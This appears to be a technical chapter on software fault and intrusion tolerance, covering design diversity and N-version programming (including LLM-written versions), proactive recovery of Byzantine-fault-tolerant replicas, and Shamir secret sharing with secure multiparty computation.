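A program can also limit the damage by continuing after an error instead of stopping. Lions argued that Ariane's inertial units could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. A rocket cannot safely stop in flight, and a unit that had shut down could not restart because the rocket's orientation was too difficult to recalculate. By contrast, the Besu team concluded from the Holesky incident that stopping would have been safer than continuing with a default setting.

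A program that checks requests can carry on when the check itself breaks by letting requests through, which engineers call failing open. Google promised to rebuild Service Control to do this, according to the incident report that Ventrata reproduced. Failing open does little harm when the check enforces quotas, since some customers may briefly use more than their share. It would be dangerous for authorisation, because an attacker who could crash the check would no longer need permission.

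The same choice arises for filters that protect AI models. In February 2026, a settings change, combined with certain requests, disrupted a safety filter that served all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud reports that customers received errors for almost two hours. If the filter had failed open, the models would have kept answering unfiltered, and anyone who knew which requests disrupted the filter could have used them to turn it off.

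## Diversity among replicas

A request that crashes one program may be harmless to another that does the same job. Design diversity means building replicas differently so that a single flaw is less likely to defeat the whole group. How much it helps depends on how often separately built programs fail on the same input.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All N versions receive the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to replicated hardware.

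Some systems use two versions and only check whether they agree. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the programs' results differed, which works for trains because stopping is safe.

The case for voting depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions need not be very good, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyist programmers. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that separate teams would seldom make errors that coincide.

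### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at a university in Virginia and another in California each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, applies 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

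Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program, because a common set would have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong.

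The 27 programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that only 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

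A shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain these common faults either, since the ones Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but some programmers who measured the angle checked for only one of these values. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

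Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three versions failed on an average of about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. Based on the individual failure rates, the figure for groups of three would have been about one if the versions had failed independently. A system certified on that assumption would therefore have failed about 40 times as often as its designers had calculated.

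### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA argued that the experiment had not followed N-version programming properly. They said it imposed no development standards, ran too few acceptance tests (200), and used short programs written as class assignments. They cited their own later study, in which six teams each wrote an aircraft control program in a different language and identical faults were rare.

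Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests and that the resulting programs were more reliable than those of any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They saw little difference in scale, as their programs averaged 554 lines and the Pascal version in the UCLA study had 1,288. They also pointed out that the UCLA study counted identical faults in the code but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ.

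Mark Joseph, one of the former students, disputed what counts as failure. He argued that failures in a majority of versions do no harm unless the wrong outputs are similar, because otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The study used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the UCLA critics, John Kelly, took part. It also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson claimed only that nobody should calculate a critical system's reliability by assuming independence, not that N-version programming was useless.

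### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain that programs can fail together even if the teams writing them don't influence one another, because some inputs are harder to handle than others, whoever writes the program.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

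P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently. The second term, the variance of difficulty, is the excess over that rate. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard, so separate teams are not enough to make failures independent.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while 1% are hard and each cause a tenth of all programs to fail. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or 100 in a million. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. The difference, 99 in a million, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs.

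The table extends the example to majority votes. It gives failures per million inputs, and in every row a single version fails 1,000 times.

| How difficulty varies | One version | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.1% of programs | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| One input in 100 defeats 10% of programs | 1,000 | 280 | 86 |
| One input in 600 defeats 60% of programs | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,138 |

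In the last row, voting reduces reliability because most programs get the hard inputs wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. Eckhardt and Lee considered such cases unlikely but showed that they are possible even when individual programs are very reliable on average.

These averages are for ordinary traffic. An attacker who sent only hard inputs would raise the second row's average failure rate for a group of three from 280 to 28,000 per million.

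Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different development processes, each with its own pattern of difficulty. In the extended model, the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance, and this covariance can be negative. If one kind of program rarely fails on the inputs that make the other fail, a mixed pair can fail together less often than it would if the failures were independent. This is the theoretical argument for requiring teams to use different methods instead of only keeping them apart.

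Designers still need to know how much their versions' failures overlap, but they can't measure this for highly reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion, and checking that would take tens of billions of tests.

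### Diversity among existing products

Writing several versions of a program is expensive, but competing products already exist for common tasks. In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-the-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) tested whether requests that triggered reported bugs in one of four SQL database servers also made the others fail. The requests seldom did, and no bug affected more than two of the four servers. Many of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash, which replication designed for crashes would miss. The sample contains only reported bugs, so it is weak evidence of how often servers fail together in use.

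In a similar study of security flaws, *Analysis of Operating System Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014) searched 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common, though systems from the same family shared more. Replicas that run differently named operating systems may therefore be less diverse than they look if those systems were developed from the same code.

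A good combination of replicas can also become unsafe when somebody discovers a new flaw. *Lazarus* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2019) describes a controller that monitors public reports of vulnerabilities and exploits, estimates the risk that the running replicas share a weakness, and replaces one of them if the risk is too high. Vulnerability databases often omit some of the systems that a flaw affects, so Lazarus also groups flaws with similar descriptions. The prototype could choose among 17 operating-system versions. However, Lazarus can only account for published flaws, and an attacker may know of an unpublished one.

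### Getting different programs to vote

Different products rarely produce identical output, even when they all work correctly. Two file servers may identify the same file by different numbers and list the same folder in different orders.

BASE, a system of wrappers by Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, makes replies from different implementations comparable by defining an abstract state. For a file service, this state is a numbered list of files and folders with their contents, and leaves out how any product stores them. Each replica runs an ordinary file server inside a wrapper. When a request arrives for object 12, the wrapper looks up its own server's identifier for that object and passes the request on. It then translates the reply, for example by sorting a folder's entries into an agreed order. Correct replicas then return matching replies, so clients can vote as usual.

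The replicas must also compare their states and repair any that are damaged. A function in each wrapper converts the server's internal data into the abstract state, and a second function does the reverse. A replica can therefore restore itself from replicas running different products.

BASE's file service needed only a modest amount of new code and performed comparably to the servers it reused. But someone has to write the common description and the wrappers, and a mistake in the description will affect every replica.

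A common specification can also reduce the diversity it is meant to support, because the more points at which versions must match, the more alike their designs become. In the UCLA aircraft study, the versions had to output intermediate values so that the voter could compare them during the calculation. The researchers acknowledged that this restricted how programmers could organise the work.

### Variants that one input cannot subvert

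Software can also generate diversity automatically. *Independence from obfuscation* (Pucella and Schneider, 2006) notes that attacks typically depend on details such as where a program keeps its data in memory. A tool can rewrite a program so that these details differ between replicas but each replica still does the same work. An attack written for one replica will then often fail on the others, unless the attacker learns how the tool rewrote them.

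*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a diversity defence that does not depend on secrecy. The system gives the same input to two or more variants of one program and monitors them for differences in behaviour. The variants are built so that, for a given class of attack, no single input can subvert them all.

Some attacks make a program jump to a particular memory address. Suppose every valid address in variant A begins with a 0 and every valid address in variant B begins with a 1. The attacker must send both variants the same address, which can be valid in only one of them. If it works in A, it makes B crash, and the monitor stops the system before the attack can do damage. This defense works even if the attacker knows the whole design.

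A second technique protects against injected code by putting a tag in front of every machine instruction. Each variant has a different tag, and the system checks the tag before running the instruction. Code that an attacker sends to both variants can carry the right tag for only one.

Let S_A and S_B be the sets of inputs that subvert variants A and B through a given kind of attack. The construction makes these sets disjoint, so no input can subvert both variants through that kind of attack, however many flaws the program has. Unlike the argument for N-version programming, this one doesn't rely on statistics.

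The guarantee covers only the classes of attack that the designer built the variants to detect. If the program fails to check a password, both variants will let the intruder in and the monitor will detect no difference. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extended the method to another class, attacks that corrupt data. Their variants store a user's identity number in different forms, so a value that an attacker writes into both represents a different number in each.

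Two variants also can't form a majority when they diverge, so the system can stop but can't safely continue. An attacker who can no longer take control of the service can therefore still shut it down by repeating the attack. The monitor and the part that copies inputs are not replicated, and the argument holds only if both work correctly.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using programs written by these models. The study gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations drawn from five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs.

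Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is very large, although a small one would contain them.

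Joint failures still occurred when the programming language or coding tool was changed. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 joint failures, and many pairs of programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But this comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any group with two better members outvotes it. Voting did much less against the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each.

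Eighteen of the programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and the number of failing groups is close to the number expected if all 18 failed on the same inputs. In that case, a Byzantine-tolerant group of four programs drawn at random from the full set would have about a 48% chance of including at least two with the shared mistake. A single request could then cause more failures than the one the group can tolerate, even though the programs came from different tools, models and languages.

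Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, where an attacker would look first.

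The best pairing of models solved 97% of the problems by voting, while the best single model solved 98%. Adding weaker versions to a strong one can therefore reduce reliability. The comparison did not include the largest models available in 2026, so the percentages may not hold for stronger ones.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found more benefit from mixing human-written and model-written programs. They compared model-written programs for three small tasks, such as deciding whether one number divides the factorial of another, with thousands of human-written ones that predate language models. Where single programs failed on average once in 100,000 inputs, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than one alone, two model-written programs 119 times less often, and a mixed pair 407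 times less often. Some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

Almeida and colleagues count a pair as failing only if both programs fail. That measure suits a system that can recognise the right answer when the two programs disagree, but a voter with only two different answers cannot identify the right one. They also warn that their largest improvements may be inflated, because at very low failure rates the result can depend on a single remaining type of fault. People now write much of their new code with language models, so an independent human version is getting harder to find.

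### What diversity costs

Somebody must write or buy each implementation in a diverse group, test it, and update it whenever the specification changes. If n = 3f + 1 and one flaw may disable every replica that shares an implementation, no implementation can run on more than f replicas. The group therefore needs at least four implementations, whatever its size. Even four may be too few if several share a flaw, as happened on Holesky, where three of the five implementations had the same mistake.

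Each implementation also adds its own flaws for attackers to exploit. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given product. If four replicas run the same product, the attacker has a 10% chance of compromising all of them. If they run four different products with independent flaws, the chance of compromising two or more, which is more than the system can tolerate, falls to 5%. But the chance of compromising at least one rises to 34%. If every replica holds the same confidential data, diversity therefore makes theft more than three times as likely in this example.

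The trade-off improves as the products become more secure. If each product has a 1% chance of being broken into, diversity cuts the risk of exceeding the fault bound from 1% to 0.06%, while the risk of at least one break-in rises from 1% to about 4%. Diversity therefore works best for a service that must keep running and giving correct answers, and whose components are already hard to attack. For a service that mainly has to keep secrets, the same money may be better spent on improving one implementation.

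## Restoring compromised replicas over time

Running different programs forces an attacker to find several flaws, but it doesn't limit how long the attacker has to find them. PBFT's fault bound applies to the system's whole lifetime. A group of four replicas tolerates one fault in total, so an attacker who takes over one replica this year and a second next year has exceeded the bound. Castro and Liskov consider that guarantee too weak for a service meant to run for years.

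The first break-in may go unnoticed, because a compromised replica can follow the protocol until the attacker controls enough others. Castro and Liskov therefore restore every replica on a regular schedule, even if nothing suggests it is compromised. They call this proactive recovery. The system can then survive any number of faults over its life, as long as no more than f replicas fail within a limited time window. Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung introduced this kind of guarantee in 1991, and Castro and Liskov extended it to replicated services of any kind.

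### How a replica recovers

Nobody can rely on a compromised replica to restart itself. Each machine therefore has three parts that an attacker cannot alter without physical access. A watchdog timer interrupts the machine at regular intervals. Read-only memory holds a small recovery program and the other replicas' public keys. A secure coprocessor stores the replica's private key and signs messages without revealing it. Recovery proceeds as follows:

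1. **Interrupt.** The timer runs out and hands control to the recovery program. If the replica believes it is the primary, it first tells the others to move to the next view, so they don't have to wait for a timeout.
2. **Reboot.** The recovery program saves the replica's data to disk and restarts the machine from a clean copy of the operating system and the service. It checks that copy against a digest, a short fingerprint of the correct code, in the read-only memory. The reboot removes any software the intruder installed.
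3. **New keys.** The replica discards the keys that authenticated its incoming messages and sends out new ones, signed by the coprocessor. An intruder who copied the old keys can no longer use them to impersonate other machines to the replica.
4. **Ceiling.** The replica asks the others how many requests they have processed and works out the highest request number it could legitimately have reached. It deletes any records above that number and sends no messages above it until it has a verified checkpoint.
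5. **Recovery request.** The replica sends a signed request that goes through the usual agreement protocol. Each of the others changes its own keys when it executes this request, because the intruder may know those as well.
6. **Data check.** The replica compares its data with the group's. A tree of digests covers the data, so the replica can start at the top, follow only the branches that differ and fetch only the damaged or outdated pages.

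A recovering replica keeps its data and, except while it reboots, continues to process requests. Most recovering replicas are healthy, and wiping a healthy one could itself raise the number of faulty replicas to f + 1, one more than the system can tolerate.

Changing keys also prevents an attacker from accumulating votes. Suppose the attacker controls replica 1 on Monday and replica 2 on Tuesday. Only one replica is faulty at any moment, but a third replica that gathers votes over both days could count two false ones. To prevent this, whenever a replica changes keys, it discards votes that do not yet form a quorum and rejects later messages that use the old keys.

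### The window of vulnerability

The window of vulnerability is the period within which no more than f replicas may fail. Castro and Liskov give its length as

T_v = 2T_k + T_r,

where T_k is the longest time between key changes and T_r is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. The term 2T_k appears because the votes in a quorum may date from any time within an interval of that length.

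In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov measured how short the window of vulnerability could be for a file service with four replicas that changed keys every 15 seconds. They measured slowdown relative to the same service without recovery.

| File system size | Reboot | Full recovery | Each replica recovers every | Window | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
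| 205 MB | 1 s | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |
| 205 MB | 30 s | 42.6 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 143.7 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |

The four replicas take turns recovering, so the recovery period must be at least four times as long as one recovery. With the larger file system, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds needed for a recovery, so the window of vulnerability grows with the amount of data.

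In these experiments, Castro and Liskov simulated the coprocessor, the read-only memory and the timer in software, and paused the replica to simulate each reboot. The 1.5-minute window depends on a one-second reboot, which they thought a suitably configured machine could achieve. An attacker can also lengthen the window by flooding the network to slow recovery. The other replicas can time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long, but they can't guarantee that it will finish.

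### An attacker who needs ten days per replica

Suppose an attacker needs ten days to break into each replica and works on one at a time. The group has four replicas and tolerates one faulty replica (f = 1), so the attacker wins by controlling two at once. Without recovery, the attacker controls one replica on day 10 and a second on day 20.

With recovery, the attacker must keep control of the first replica for the ten days it takes to break into the second. If each replica restarts every P days and the first break-in comes at a random point in that cycle, the chance of keeping control long enough is 1 − 10/P when P is more than ten, and zero otherwise.

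| Each replica restarts every | Longest hold on the first replica | Chance that the second falls in time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Unlimited | 100% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 67% |
| 12 days | 12 days | 17% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0% |

The 17% understates the risk of a 12-day period, because an attacker who can see the restarts can time the first break-in to come just after one, and an attacker who fails can try again. Only a period shorter than ten days stops this attacker permanently.

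Frequent restarts do not protect the system if the attacker can prepare in advance. An attacker who spends 20 days developing two attacks and launches them in the same hour can control two replicas at once, even if every replica restarts daily.

### Delaying a recovery

The seven-day schedule also assumes that the restarts happen on time. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, argued that an asynchronous system cannot ensure this, and described an attack on the recovery scheme of CODEX, an existing system. A compromised replica can slow its clock to postpone its recovery while the attacker tries to compromise the others. In the example, a clock that runs 30% slow would stretch seven days to ten, which gives the attacker enough time to succeed.

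Castro and Liskov's watchdog timer partly addresses this objection, because an intruder cannot slow it remotely. But the timer controls only when recovery starts. To finish, the replica needs messages from the others over a network that the attacker may be flooding. Castro and Liskov accept that a limit on failures per window is an assumption about timing, but they consider it unavoidable because too many faulty replicas could destroy the service's data before any recovered.

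In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues divide each machine into two parts. The main part runs the service, and an attacker may take it over completely. A small trusted part, which they call a wormhole, starts recoveries and enforces their timing. It could be a smartcard or a separate circuit board, and it communicates with the other wormholes over an isolated network with known delays. The design assumes that wormholes can crash but never misbehave, so the protection depends on an attacker never reaching them.

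The wormholes also support reactive recovery, in which replicas act against a visibly faulty member, such as one that is flooding the network, without waiting for its scheduled restart. If f + 1 replicas report that they have definitely detected a fault, at least one of them is correct, so the accused replica restarts at once. If some of the f + 1 only suspect a fault, the accused replica may just be overloaded, so it waits for a reserved time slot. This prevents false alarms from taking too many healthy replicas out of service at the same time.

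Reserving these slots makes the regular cycle longer. If k replicas recover at once and each recovery takes at most T_D, the full cycle takes

⌈n/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × T_D,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With six replicas, f = 1, k = 1 and recoveries of 2.5 minutes, the cycle takes 30 minutes, compared with 15 without the reserved slots. Visible attacks therefore end sooner, but a hidden intruder can stay twice as long. Sousa and colleagues expect detection to work mainly against automated attacks such as worms, which make little effort to hide.

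### Extra replicas to cover for absent ones

A restarting replica cannot vote. In a group of four with f = 1, a quorum has three members. If one replica is malicious and stays silent while a healthy one restarts, only two are left to vote, so the service remains safe but loses liveness until the restart is complete.

To keep running, the group must be able to form a quorum of q replicas while f are faulty and k are recovering:

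q ≤ n − f − k.

As before, two quorums must overlap in more than f replicas, so 2q − n > f. Putting the largest possible q into this condition gives n − 2f − 2k > f, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1. Tolerating one fault during one recovery therefore takes six replicas, with quorums of four. Each recovering replica requires two extra replicas because its absence makes every quorum one vote smaller, which reduces the overlap between two quorums by two, while each added replica increases the overlap by only one.

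Platania, Obenshain and colleagues estimated in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* that, for a service with a large amount of data, restarting a replica at a bad moment could delay requests for hours in a group of 3f + 1 machines. The extra machines in a group of 3f + 2k + 1 would reduce that delay to less than a second.

### The same program has the same hole

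Recovery removes the intruder but leaves the flaw that let the intruder in. In the example, the attacker spends most of the ten days finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. If the replica restarts with the same program, the attacker can repeat the attack, perhaps in five minutes.

Suppose the four replicas run four different programs and restart every ten minutes. The attacker has a working attack on the first program on day 10 and on the second on day 20. The attacker then runs both attacks and controls two replicas five minutes later. Recovery has delayed the failure by almost no time, since the service would also have failed on day 20 without it. If all four replicas run the same program, the first attack works on all of them and the service fails on day 10.

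Even without added diversity, Castro and Liskov expect recovery to help against bugs whose effects build up over time, such as memory leaks, and against attacks that take longer than the window of vulnerability to succeed. To make repeated attacks take longer, they suggest generating a new, randomised version of the software each time a replica recovers. This may not hold off an attacker for long, but it only has to do so until the next restart.

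### A new version at every restart

In a system built by Platania and colleagues, each machine has a read-only disc with a clean operating system, a partly compiled copy of the service, and a special compiler. At each restart, the compiler uses a new 64-bit random number to change the program's layout, so an attack written for the old layout will probably fail. It inserts instructions that do nothing, replaces others with equivalents and rearranges how the program uses memory.

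The alternative is to rotate among existing products, as the Lazarus controller does with its 17 operating-system versions, but an attacker can wait for a vulnerable combination. If the group runs four versions chosen at random each day, and the attacker has attacks for two of the 17, both will be running on about 4% of days, so the wait would be about 23 days on average. By contrast, a compiler with 2⁶⁴ possible seeds will almost never produce the same variant twice.

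A separate computer restarts each server on a schedule by switching its power off and on over an isolated network. Unlike Sousa and colleagues' wormholes, this computer accepts no reports from the replicas, because Platania and colleagues feared that an attacker could reach it that way. The system therefore can't restart a misbehaving replica early.

The amount of data limits how often replicas can restart. In a group of seven, checking and replacing a terabyte took 8 hours and 41 minutes, which allows at most two restarts a day across the whole group. Platania and colleagues calculated that one restart a day would give such a group a 95% chance of lasting 30 years if each replica alone had a 54% chance of surviving one year. Their formula gives about 90% for such replicas, and reaching 95% requires a one-year survival chance of about 61%, but in both cases a durable group can consist of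 fairly weak replicas.

This result depends on replicas failing independently and on each new variant being as hard to attack as the last. But recompiling changes a program's layout, not its logic, so Platania and colleagues say that their method does not stop attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that worked on every variant, the group's chance of lasting 30 years would fall from 95% to about 70%.

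### Tests on power-grid control

Spire, a control system for power grids developed at Johns Hopkins University, combines this approach with the Prime protocol. Babay, one of its creators, says Spire can also spread replicas over several sites, in case an attacker cuts one off from the network. According to the DSN lab's *Spire* project page, a team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked the system in an exercise from 27 March to 7 April 2017. Machine Design reports that the team took control of a commercial system within hours but could not break into Spire in three days, even with its source code. In early 2018, Hawaiian Electric ran Spire for a week at a disused power station.

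The exercise is good evidence that Spire is hard to break into, but weaker evidence for periodic recovery, because recovery matters most after an intruder has got in and over periods much longer than three days.

### Choosing when to recover

A fixed schedule restarts many healthy replicas and can leave a compromised one running until its turn. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) use security alerts to decide when to restart each replica. A trusted controller on each machine continually estimates the probability that its replica is compromised and restarts it when that probability passes a threshold. They proved that a threshold rule of this kind is optimal in their model. The controller also enforces a maximum time between restarts, so an intruder who triggers no alerts still can't stay indefinitely.

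In tests with ten types of intrusion, the system was available more of the time and cost less to run than existing designs. It needs only 2f + k + 1 replicas because the trusted part of each machine prevents equivocation. When f and k are both 1, that is four replicas. But the model treats break-ins at different replicas as independent, on the grounds that the replicas run different software in different places. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) extends the approach to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

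*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) drops the assumption that replicas fail independently. In its model, a healthy replica's chance of failing in each period is p × (1 + m), where m is the number of failed replicas that share a weakness with it. If p is 1% and two related replicas have failed, the chance is 3%. An alert at one replica is therefore a reason to consider restarting others like it.

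The best set of replicas to restart is hard to compute because 70 replicas allow 2⁷⁰ combinations. Hammar and Li start from a simple policy, such as periodic recovery, simulate its future penalties, and look for a better decision one replica at a time. The penalties are for leaving a faulty replica running, restarting a healthy one, and having more than f replicas faulty or restarting at once. With up to 70 replicas, their method incurred lower penalties than the policies now in use.

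In this model, a newly restarted replica is as hard to break into as it was the first time, however often the attacker has succeeded before. Hammar and Li's design restarts each replica with a new operating system, which makes the assumption reasonable for attacks on the operating system. The assumption does not hold for attacks that exploit a flaw in the service program if the replica runs the same program after the restart.

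## Secret sharing and computation on hidden inputs

Restarting a compromised replica removes the intruder but cannot take back data the intruder has already copied. Every added replica that holds all the data is another place to steal it from. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each machine, storing a secret on five machines instead of one raises the chance of theft from 10% to 41%.

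Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) described this conflict for cryptographic keys. An accident can destroy a single well-guarded copy, while extra copies increase the danger of theft. In his solution, secret sharing, each of n machines holds a piece of the secret called a share. Any k shares can reconstruct the secret, and k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. With n = 5 and k = 3, the attacker has to break into three of the five machines, which has a chance of about 0.9%. The owner can lose any two machines and still recover the secret.

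The 0.9% again assumes independent break-ins, so it would not hold if the five machines shared a flaw.

### Splitting a number into shares

The scheme works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

Suppose four replicas are to hold the number 5 so that any two can recover it. The dealer, who knows the secret, picks a line with height 5 at x = 0 and a random slope, say 7. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The line is

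q(x) = 5 + 7x (mod 17),

and replica i receives q(i). The four shares are 12, 2, 9 and 16. Replica 2's share, for example, is 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2.

To recover the secret, replicas 2 and 4 pool their shares. The line rises from 2 at x = 2 to 16 at x = 4, so its slope is 14/2 = 7. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 2 − 2 × 7 = −12, or 5 modulo 17.

Replica 2's share reveals only that the line has height 2 at x = 2. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 1, a secret of 1 a slope of 9, and a secret of 5 a slope of 7. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. With ordinary arithmetic on positive whole numbers, by contrast, replica 1's share of 12 would show that the secret was less than 12.

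A faulty replica can return a false share, and two replicas that pool a true share and a false one get a wrong secret without noticing. With all four shares, the replicas can correct the error. If replica 3 reports 10 instead of 9, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) uses the general version of this method. With 3f + 1 machines, f shares reveal nothing about the secret, and the group can recover it even if f shares are wrong or missing.

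The dealer can also cheat by handing out shares that don't lie on a line, so that different pairs of replicas recover different secrets. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård (1988), in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, describe a test for this. The dealer shares a second, random number in the same way, and another participant flips a coin. Depending on the result, the dealer must reveal either the shares of the random number or, for each replica, the sum of its two shares. Neither reveals the secret. But if the secret's shares don't lie on a line, the random number's shares and the sums can't both lie on lines, so the dealer fails at least one of the two checks. Each repetition with a new random number and an honest coin flip halves a cheating dealer's chance of success.

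### Calculating with shares

Replicas can also calculate with secrets without reconstructing them. Suppose a dealer shares a second secret, 3, using the line 3 + 2x. The table gives each replica's numbers, all modulo 17.

| | Share of 5 | Share of 3 | Sum of shares | Product of shares | Product after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica 1 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Replica 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
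| Replica 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Replica 4 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Hidden value | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Shares needed to recover it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To add the secrets, each replica adds its two shares without sending any messages. The sum of the two lines is another line, 8 + 9x, whose height at zero is 5 + 3. Multiplying a secret by a publicly known number works the same way.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each replica multiplies its two shares, the results lie on the product of the two lines, 15 + 14x + 14x². This polynomial correctly equals 5 × 3 at zero, but it is a parabola, so recovering that value takes three shares instead of two. Multiplying two such parabolas would give a polynomial of degree four, which would require five shares, but the group has only four. In general, the product of two polynomials of degree f has degree 2f.

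Ben-Or and colleagues bring the degree down in two steps:

1. **Randomise.** Each replica picks a random parabola with height zero at x = 0 and gives every replica its point on it. The replicas add these points to their product shares, which changes the parabola but not the hidden 15. Without this step, the polynomial would not be fully random, because it would still be a product of two lines. In the example, the randomised parabola is 15 + 3x + 2x².
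2. **Truncate.** The replicas remove the x² term, which leaves the line 15 + 3x. Each replica's new share is a weighted sum of all the old shares, with publicly known weights. The replicas can therefore calculate it without revealing the old shares. Each one splits its old share into shares of its own, and the group adds these up with the right weights. Each replica then receives only the pieces of its own new share.

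Additions and multiplications can express any calculation with a fixed number of steps, so a group can compute a function of hidden inputs step by step and combine shares only for the final result. This is called secure multiparty computation. Adding secrets requires no communication, but multiplying them does, and this communication accounts for much of the method's overhead.

### How many parties may be corrupt

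Semi-honest parties are corrupt parties that follow the protocol but may pool what they see to learn the inputs. Byzantine parties may also send false messages, so they can make the result wrong as well as threaten secrecy.

| Corrupt parties | Behaviour | Requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Semi-honest | Private channels | Secrecy, with no chance of error |
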